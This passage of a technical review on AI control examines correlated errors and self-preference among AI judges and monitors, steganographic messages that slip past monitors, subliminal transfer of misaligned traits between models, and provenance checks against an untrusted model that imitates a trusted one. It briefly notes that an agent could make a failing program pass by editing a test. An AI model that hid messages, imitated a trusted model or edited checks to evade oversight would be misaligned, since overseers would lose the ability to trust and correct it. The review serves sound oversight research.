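Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and are always certain of their answers. Both are right on 50, each is the only one right on another 10, and both are wrong on 30. Each has an accuracy of 60%, so *c*_exp is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41.

| On the 30 questions that both get wrong | Same answer, out of 100 | Error consistency | CAPA |
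|---|---|---|---|
| They always choose different wrong answers | 50 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| They choose the same wrong answer 10 times | 60 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| They always choose the same wrong answer | 80 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model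 51%.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for AI oversight, because people will rely on AI reviewers most for work they cannot check themselves. Kim and colleagues saw the same trend and also found more overlap in mistakes among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

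CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which they seldom are. As a result, it overstates the similarity of unrelated models that choose the same tempting wrong answer. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using other models' answers to estimate how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong option is. For example, if two models each fail 10% of questions at some level of difficulty, they should both fail about 1% of those questions by chance. The method treats any excess as dependence and gives it more weight on easy questions.

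One study measured dependence among 18 models, then used three of them as judges on a different set of questions. Its adjusted measure of joint failure had a correlation of 0.51 with over-endorsement, which occurs when a judge's "correct" verdicts are less reliable for a particular model than for models in general. On a separate mathematics test, the correlation was 0.44. The unadjusted rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer did not predict over-endorsement. These results support the finding by Goel and colleagues that judges are lenient towards models that err like them, but an overseer who chose a poor measure of similarity could miss the problem.

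### Choosing a monitor from another family

A monitor from the untrusted model's own family can predict that model's text well, so it should notice when the model departs from its habits. This similarity is a handicap for finding faults, because the two models may make the same mistakes. If both habitually omit a size limit on uploaded files, for example, the untrusted model's code will look normal to the monitor, which may not notice that the limit is missing.

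Choosing a monitor from another family reduces this problem, but by less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

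*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

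Instead of having several monitors vote, an overseer can send an output for checking if any one of them flags it. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, they would both miss 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. Correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.60 across the pairs of judges that Kohli tested, which would give between 7% and 14%. A second monitor is worth having even at the top of that range, and one less similar to the first is worth more. Adding a second monitor also produces more false alarms, up to twice as many if the two seldom raise the same ones.

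The quality of the judges still matters more than their variety. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and that including good judges helped more than mixing families. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that were closely linked to each other or to the model under review. This raised accuracy from 84.7% for a simple vote to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by their accuracy alone reached 88.1%.

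Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kuai and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same wrong answers more often than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. Shared training data is one possible cause. The human graders may also have followed conventions that nobody had explained to the judges, in which case some of the "errors" are only differences of interpretation.

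### Hiding the author's identity

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that telling a judge who wrote a piece of work makes little difference to its rating. Telling a judge that it had written an insecure piece of code, or that another model had, typically moved the judge's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Hiding authorship may therefore do little to stop judges favouring their own work.

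Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered far more. Khullar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate its own software fixes. In a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it was asked in a follow-up to writing the fix, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in one response. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same fixes in the same formats and stayed at 99%. In another test, this bias made a judge five times as likely to approve insecure code. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

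Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest that a model has to recognise the work in some way before it becomes lenient. It is not known whether a close imitation would trigger the same leniency, but either way there is a simple fix, which is for the overseer to copy the output into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. This also guards against mistakes in testing, because a developer who tested a monitor only on other models' work would not see the bias.

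Rewriting the text to disguise its author is harder to justify. Roytburg and colleagues re-examined an experiment that used synonyms and paraphrases to reduce self-preference. After controlling for question difficulty, they found no self-preference in two of the three judges. A rewrite can also remove details that the monitor needs. Disguising the author doesn't help with shared mistakes either, because a monitor that doesn't know about a fault will miss it regardless of who it thinks wrote the code.

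The monitor's prompt can omit which model wrote the output with little loss, as long as the overseer records it in the log. The overseer can then apply stricter rules to the untrusted model's work, such as a lower threshold for human review, without relying on the monitor to be stricter.

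## Messages and traits hidden in ordinary-looking output

A model could hide information in text that looks normal in style and content, even to a monitor that judges the text fairly. Researchers call this steganography. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and the model's choice among them could depend on information that the answer never states. A reader who knew how the choice depended on that information could recover it.

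### What makes a hidden message undetectable

The classical definition comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which revises a paper he presented in 1998. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, are planning an escape, and a warden reads every message between them. The warden knows how likely Alice would be to send each possible message if she had nothing to hide. Call that distribution *C*, and call the distribution of her messages when they do hide something *S*. Cachin measures the difference by relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in bits:

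D(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σ *C*(*y*) × log₂[*C*(*y*)/*S*(*y*)]

Like total variation distance, relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Alice's system is then perfectly secure, meaning that reading her messages doesn't help the warden detect hidden ones. If the relative entropy is at most ε, a warden who never makes a false accusation will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.1 bits, that is at least 93% of the time. Over 100 independent messages at 0.1 bits each, though, the lower limit falls to 2^(−10), or about 1 in 1,000, so a deviation small enough to protect an occasional message may not protect a long correspondence.

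Cachin warns that the definition's value depends on how accurately it describes ordinary messages. Random bits would hide a message perfectly if prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow that.

For language models, *C* is hard to obtain. It should represent what the untrusted model would write if it were hiding nothing. A sample of the trusted model's outputs is a poor substitute because the untrusted model also writes differently for innocent reasons. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that collecting harmless examples of a model's written reasoning is circular, since it requires already knowing which examples are harmless.

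Perfect security is consistent with the earlier result that a perfect copy of a trusted model is as safe as the original. A perfect copy matches the trusted model on every input, including any secret in the input, so its wording can't depend on the secret any more than the trusted model's would. But a steganographic system only has to match on average over all the messages it might send, so its wording can depend on the message.

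### How much an output can carry

The number of acceptable ways to write a text limits how much hidden information it can carry, so a text with only one acceptable version can carry none. If an answer has 200 words, and each could be either of two equally suitable words, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible answers. The answer can therefore carry at most 200 hidden bits, enough for 25 characters of plain text.

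A hidden message has less room if it must also leave the model's usual word frequencies unchanged. Each choice can then carry no more than its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each option. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, but one that normally goes the same way 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits.

| Output | Most it can carry without changing the usual frequencies |
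|---|---|
| 200 words, each an even choice between two | 200 bits |
| 200 words, each a 90–10 choice between two | 94 bits |
| One of eight equally common labels | 3 bits |
| "Yes" or "no", equally common | 1 bit |
| A fully determined answer | 0 bits |

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much choice real models have by converting the average entropy per token into an effective number of options for the next token. Training a raw text predictor to be an assistant typically cut this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the training could cut it from 12 to 1.2 (from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26). The number usually fell further as the answer went on.

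Attributing output to a model and hiding a message in that output both depend on the model having a choice of what to write, so tasks that make attribution hard also leave little room for a hidden message. Even a very short message can still be dangerous, because one bit is enough to tell another model whether to go ahead with something they have already agreed on.

### Subliminal learning

Information can also pass between models without anyone intending it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They call it subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait by training on data unrelated to that trait.

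Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, then had it produce purely numerical data that did not refer to it. They trained a student model on these numbers. When questioned, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

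Another test used a misaligned teacher model, meaning one with harmful tendencies. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. If an organisation's trusted model is related to its untrusted one and was trained on the untrusted model's outputs, the trusted model could have inherited an unwanted trait from data that looked harmless to every reviewer.

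#### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about student and teacher models that start with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a single small enough training step on any output from the teacher, whatever its topic, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

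A simple case shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount *a*. On any given input, their outputs then differ by about *Ja*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size η changes the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*Ja*. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

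*a* · (η*J*ᵀ*Ja*) = η|*Ja*|²

This can't be negative, whatever the input. If the two models had started far apart, *a* would be large and the approximation would fail, so making their outputs more alike would not necessarily bring their parameters closer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, and it covers only one step. It also doesn't directly describe a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because such a teacher has the same parameters as the student.

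In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied subliminal learning over many training steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. On average, the training steps pointed only very slightly towards the teacher's skill (a cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). When they removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

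#### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations, and training on the numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Cancelling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed almost all the transfer. Directions taken from Qwen helped predict Qwen's outputs but were much less useful between Qwen and another model, OLMo, which would explain why traits seldom pass between unrelated models.

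Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that the link between the trait and the numbers is an accident of the model's parameters. They added the same random noise to the teacher and the student. If the numbers had a meaningful connection with the animal, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but it strengthened it by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Unlike Blank and colleagues, they found that students learned a steering vector only when the teacher's trait came from one, not from a prompt.

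Student models may pick up something cruder than their teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat 42% of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

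#### How fragile the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on, and only at some add-on sizes. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 20% with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA-style training. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results also depended on LoRA.

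A student model's failure to acquire a trait is weak evidence that its training data are clean. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got nearly complete transfer in the 8-billion-parameter version. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could identify the teacher's trait even in some data that had not affected the student. Some students acquired the trait after the researchers changed the training.

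Checking the meaning of the data doesn't help much either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences faithfully. Training on the paraphrases made another copy of the model up to 19 percentage points more likely to name that animal. For dolphins, the rise was 18 points even when every sentence was hostile to dolphins. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

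#### Detecting and preventing it

Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a dataset most probable. In the standard test with numbers, 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the right animal. Amjith and colleagues instead examined how training had changed the student's parameters, and identified the trait in nearly every student.

Some remedies change the training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student for drifting from its original behaviour, most heavily early in training. In students trained on worked mathematics answers, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. It barely changed the average gain in mathematics, which was 22.2 points instead of 23.0, but one Llama model lost 7.3 points of its gain.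 The method did little in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, where accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. There, the transfer slowed at first but sped up again as the penalty faded.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) limits a model's movement in the direction associated with a trait, which reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5%. This method requires some knowledge of the trait. Egan and colleagues avoid this requirement by training copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher. What the copies learn about each task varies, but the trait should change all of them in much the same way, so the most consistent change is the one to inspect and perhaps remove. They tested only animal preferences, and a trait that the tasks themselves required would be harder to separate from the effects of the tasks.

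These remedies were mostly tested on accidental transfer. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a deliberately built version of this transfer worked between different models and survived paraphrasing by another model. The safest course is therefore not to train the trusted model on the untrusted model's outputs at all.

### Why this is not coordination

Subliminal learning changes a model through training, and just reading the numbers does not have the same effect. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues also showed the data to models without training them, and the models could not identify the trait. The transfer doesn't require any awareness on the teacher's part, and the student doesn't decode a message.

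Covert coordination requires a sender with a reason to hide something, a receiver that knows the code and has a use for the message, and a code that they agreed on or arrived at independently. Anwar and colleagues describe early signs that current models can hide information in text, but mostly when researchers instruct or train them to, and less well on more complex tasks.

A hidden message has to be useful to somebody, so Anwar and colleagues propose looking for its effects. The overseer gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, then compares how much it helps each one. If the text raises the receiver's accuracy on some task from 50% to 80%, but the trusted model's only from 50% to 60%, the gap is 20 points. This method doesn't need a sample of harmless text. But the overseer must guess which task the message would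 help with, and a gap could also appear just because the trusted model is weaker.

### Rewriting and narrow formats

An overseer can also reduce how much hidden information an output can carry, without knowing whether it contains any. One way is to have a trusted model rewrite the untrusted model's answers before anyone else receives them. Because the trusted model chooses the words, most information that depended on the original wording is lost.

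Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured this by having GPT-3.5 rewrite text that came mostly from GPT-4. They preferred a weaker model because it would be less able to recognise and preserve a hidden message. Under the best conditions, none of the hiding methods they tried got more than 3 bits through per kilobyte of text. A 200-word answer would then carry at most three or four bits, compared with 200 in the earlier example. Roger and Greenblatt believe answers can stay good even with a weaker rewriter, because rewriting an answer is often easier than writing one from scratch.

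That limit was measured for particular methods and models from 2023 and is not a theoretical one. At this rate, a million words could still carry about 18,000 bits. Rewriting is less effective against information carried by something other than the wording, although Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that a rewriter that knew what to look for could remove much of it.

A classifier may misattribute the new text to the trusted model, just as it may misattribute other rewrites. A faithful rewrite will also include any harmful advice from the original. The overseer should therefore keep the original text and check its content as well.

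The other way is to narrow the permitted format. A model that must choose one of eight labels can convey at most 3 bits per answer. The restriction has to apply to the content, because a form with a large free-text box leaves nearly as much room for hidden messages as ordinary prose.

Strict formats can make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring structured output lowered the quality of reasoning and writing in open models, while recent closed models seemed largely unaffected. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss in mathematics to models having to fill in the format before they have finished reasoning. Both found that letting the model reason freely before it fills in the format recovers most of the loss. Free reasoning leaves plenty of room for a hidden message, so an overseer who allows it should pass only the final, structured answer to other models.

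## Evidence of origin and conduct that does not rest on style

Overseers who can't rely on a text's style can keep records of which model ran, rerun the model, or watermark its output. They can also study what an agent does or what happens inside the model. All of these methods require more access than auditing the text alone.

### Signed logs and trusted hardware

The easiest evidence of origin to collect is a log entry that the serving software writes whenever a model answers. The software computes a hash, a short string that changes if the request, the reply or the model's name changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the entry. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, a missing entry leaves a mismatch between the entries on either side. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes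 fuller agent records that link reasoning, retrieved documents, tool calls, memory and messages between agents.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key recorded a certain model as the source of the output, but the record may be wrong. A misconfigured server will sign false entries, and so will an agent that gets hold of the key. An outside customer also has to trust the operator.

Trusted hardware reduces that dependence on the operator. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware attests to what is running. At launch, it measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can compare the measurement with the expected one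 before sending any requests.

Hardware attestation identifies a model only if the measurement covers the model's weights and the customer knows what measurement the right weights should produce. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. It also notes that the customer now has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the operator.

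The slowdown is small on a well-configured system. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1% to 3% when serving models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but 30% to 40% with unadapted standard software. Cai and colleagues, using an older chip, lost 3% of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. A full attestation took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on this kind of hardware.

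Attestation's main weakness is physical access. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses attestation to prove properties of models, assumes that the processors are trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to a machine could extract the keys that sign attestations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards designs that give up resistance to physical attacks for speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments could rely on it. This weakness matters most to a customer who distrusts the company that owns the machines, and less to an organisation worried about its own model, because the model can't open up a server.

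### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A verifier with a copy of the stated model can rerun a request and check whether it gets the same reply. Exact comparison rarely works, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different replies.

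Their method allows for rounding but removes the deliberate randomness. Many serving programs choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores:

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. The program picks the token with the highest *z*. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the random sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. The verifier then measures how far the *z* of the token in the reply falls below the highest *z*.

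Suppose the verifier's highest value is 8.1, for "list", but the reply has "array", which has a value of 8.0. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.1. If the reply instead has "table", which has a value of 3.2, the gap is 4.9, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per number almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at false positive rates of up to 1%. Compressing only the model's working memory was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

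In one test, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model with the wrong seed. Its replies had exactly the right distribution, so no test of style could have distinguished them from replies generated with the correct seed. On the two smaller models, recomputation detected the wrong seed within about 100 to 500 tokens. An untrusted model that copied the trusted model's style perfectly would fail in the same way unless it also chose the tokens that the trusted model would choose with the correct seed.

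Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole reply at once. A random sample of requests is enough to find a persistent problem, but an occasional one is harder to detect. If another model answers 1% of requests, the verifier has to rerun about 300 to have a 95% chance of including even one of that model's replies, and that reply may be too short to give a clear result.

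The verifier needs the weights, the seed and the sampling code, which an operator has but a customer of a closed model does not. To let customers verify a closed model, *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a set of weights in advance and later prove, without revealing them, that it used them. Changing the weights shifts the model's scores systematically, while runs with the committed weights differ only by numerical noise.

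#### Comparing activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations instead of tokens. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the stated model over the same text and checks whether its values are roughly the same size as the saved ones.

| What the provider ran | Values out of 128 that disagreed |
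|---|---|
| The stated model, on various chips and software | At most 28 |
| The stated model with a hidden instruction | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

With a threshold of 38, the method made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues expect more trouble with slightly fine-tuned models, which could include a newer version of the trusted model.

Checking activations has a more basic problem, because the provider could have one model write the text and then run the stated model over it to produce the right activations. Karvonen and colleagues say that such a check therefore proves "reconstructability", meaning that the stated model processed the text, but not that the stated model wrote it. Overseers worried about imitation also need the token check.

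#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can in principle prove the whole computation without anyone rerunning it, but the process is very slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one existing system would take about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. A false step outside the sample goes undetected, however strong the proofs of the other steps are. If a computation has 80 steps and the verifier samples eight, a single false step has a 90% chance of being missed.

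### Watermarks

Unlike a log, which stays with the operator, a watermark goes wherever the text goes. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from a fingerprint because somebody adds a watermark deliberately, and only someone with the right key can test for it.

In a common scheme, the serving software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The division looks random and changes at every step. The software raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before it chooses one. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If *G* of *n* tokens are green, the test statistic is

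*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If it contains 130, *z* is 4.2, and the chance of unmarked text containing at least that many is less than 1 in 50,000. A 20-token text with the same share of green tokens has a *z* of only 1.3, which is too low to show that the text is marked.

The mark takes little work to add, but like attribution by style, it depends on the model having real choices about what to write, so a short correction to existing code may carry almost no mark.

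Text with a clear watermark probably came from software using that watermark's key. Liu and colleagues include removal and forgery among the threats to watermarks, so neither the presence nor the absence of one proves whether a particular model wrote the text. A model trained on watermarked text can also reproduce the watermark, which is a problem if the untrusted model has learned from the trusted one.

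### Habits in an agent's actions

Models differ in how they read files, run commands, edit and test when they work as coding agents. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to identify the model behind an agent. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results.

LIDAR tests agents on three small repair jobs, each in two versions. For one job, only the second version tells the agent to run the tests before finishing. For another, the second version makes the first test run fail with a temporary error. For the last, it includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. From the six runs, LIDAR calculates 272 features, such as whether the agent tested its last edit or retried after an error without looking into the cause.

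On the first job, for instance, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. The table shows how often LIDAR and two text-based methods picked the right model out of 24. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Method | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, from answers to fixed questions | 44.6% | 56.7% | 56.1% |
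| MMD test, from the distribution of replies | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| LIDAR, from the agent's runs | 91.4% | 98.9% | 96.3% |

The columns are three harnesses, and LIDAR needed separate reference runs for each, 90 per model. LIDAR depends partly on style, because some of its features describe the agent's messages, such as whether the agent reports a test result.

LIDAR was less accurate when samples could come from models outside its list of known models. With 16 known models, it accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of their samples, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from four unknown models. Wang and colleagues call the results behavioural evidence rather than attestation. They did not test whether one model could deliberately imitate another's way of working. An imitator would have to copy many habits, because the most informative group of features typically supplied only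 10% to 12% of the evidence.

*AgentProv*, which identifies models by their choice of tools, did test imitation. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. A full audit uses 20 such situations with 50 requests each and costs well under a dollar.

The researchers asked two smaller GPT models to choose tools as larger GPT models would. Even when the prompt included examples of the larger model's choices, both imitators failed the test, and their choices were slightly further from the target than with no instructions. A small Qwen model trained on a larger one's choices passed in the situations it had trained on but failed in 12 new ones, which is a good reason to keep some test situations private. The training experiment covered only one pair of models and 48 training situations, so a more thorough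 imitator might well pass.

### What internal states can add

Two models can write almost identically and still work differently inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved this for a class of models that includes ordinary language models. Such a model turns its input *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), which we can picture as an arrow. Each possible output *y* has an arrow *g*(*y*) too, and the output's probability depends on how well the two line up:

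P(*y* | *x*) = e^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ e^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

The sum is over all possible outputs *y*′. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their arrows are varied enough, a single linear transformation (a combination of rotating, stretching and skewing) turns one model's arrows into the other's. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, the arrows may not be nearly equivalent.

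Two hypothetical image classifiers each represent three labels as arrows. The first has "cat" at 0°, "dog" at 60° and "truck" at 120°, while the second has "dog" and "truck" swapped. If the label arrows have length 10 and a picture of a cat produces an arrow of length 1 at 0°, both models give "cat" a probability of 99.3%. Doubling the length of the label arrows raises this to 99.995%. The outputs become more alike as the label arrows lengthen, but no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. The first model still places "cat" closer to "dog" and the second places it closer to "truck", but this difference appears in the outputs only in the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels.

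Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between some real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, larger networks tended to have more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models. The proof shows that such pairs exist but does not establish that they are common.

The result means that an imitator's internal activity may distinguish it from the trusted model even when its text does not. It also means that overseers can't rely on tools built for the trusted model. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect something such as deception. A probe trained on the trusted model may respond to the wrong pattern in the untrusted model, however similar their outputs are. Overseers would have to train and test the probe on the untrusted model itself, which requires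 access to its activations and reliable examples of the conduct they want to detect.

Unusual activations are weak evidence of bad intentions, since two harmless models can differ as much as the classifiers did. Even when the vectors match exactly, the theorem covers only the last step before the output, so earlier layers could still compute those vectors in different ways.

### Knowing the author and checking the work

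A perfect record of origin does not show that an output is harmless. Suppose a signed log correctly shows that the trusted model wrote a script, and the script deletes customer records because somebody gave the model the wrong folder. Overseers trust that model not to work against them, but it can still make mistakes. Most of what an untrusted model writes may also be harmless. Overseers can use origin to decide which outputs to check more closely, but they still have to find out what an output does.

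#### Tests

If a program should refuse uploaded files above a certain size, a test can send it a file that is too big and check whether the program refuses it. The result does not depend on who wrote the program or how familiar its comments look, so an untrusted model cannot change it by copying a trusted model's style. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) emphasises that people can run and inspect code, but points out that human intentions and a model's hidden reasoning are not code. A test can show what a program did with one input, but not why the model wrote it that way or whether its instructions were sensible.

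Tests also miss behavior they don't cover, and they may be wrong. In the job with the outdated test, the agent's instructions were to convert usernames to lower case, but the test required it to keep capital letters. A correct program therefore failed, and an agent could have made it pass by editing the test. Wang and colleagues ran a separate check that the agent couldn't change, which is a sensible precaution for any overseer.

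#### Permissions

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, and they work without anyone having to judge its output. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete the records, whatever its style. The software that grants permission should not accept evidence of origin in place of permission. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, keeps detailed records of what happened but never accepts them as authorisation to act.

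Permissions cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with the access its job requires. An agent that fixes security bugs must be able to edit security code, so it can introduce a new bug. Tighter limits also slow the work, because people have to approve exceptions.

Another check examines what justifies each action an agent takes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies this check to the agent's choice of tool, the details it fills in and its interpretation of the task. For example, if an agent is about to pay an invoice, the account number should come from the invoice and not from an unrelated email. However, a language model makes these judgments, so it could miss the same things that other AI judges miss.

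#### Human review

People can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, including instructions that made no sense. But a familiar style can influence a reviewer who only reads the code and its explanation more easily than it can influence the other checks. Review is more reliable if the reviewer works out what a change will do before reading the model's account of it, and compares that effect with what the job required. This is slow, and it fails when the reviewer lacks the expertise or has too much to read.

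These checks work best together because they fail in different ways. Tests may miss a flaw that only a rare input triggers, but a reviewer might see it in the code, and permissions might limit what the code can access. Even a check that misses half of all harmful outputs can be worth having, as the earlier calculation showed.

Checks on the work itself are weaker when the output cannot be run. Reviewers can test code that enforces an upload limit, but they cannot test strategic advice or a summary of 200 research papers in the same way. They can check some of the sources and calculations, but may have to take much of the rest on trust. Evidence of origin is most valuable for this kind of work. Overseers should get it from a log or a recomputation, because an imitator has plenty of room to sound like the trusted model in prose.
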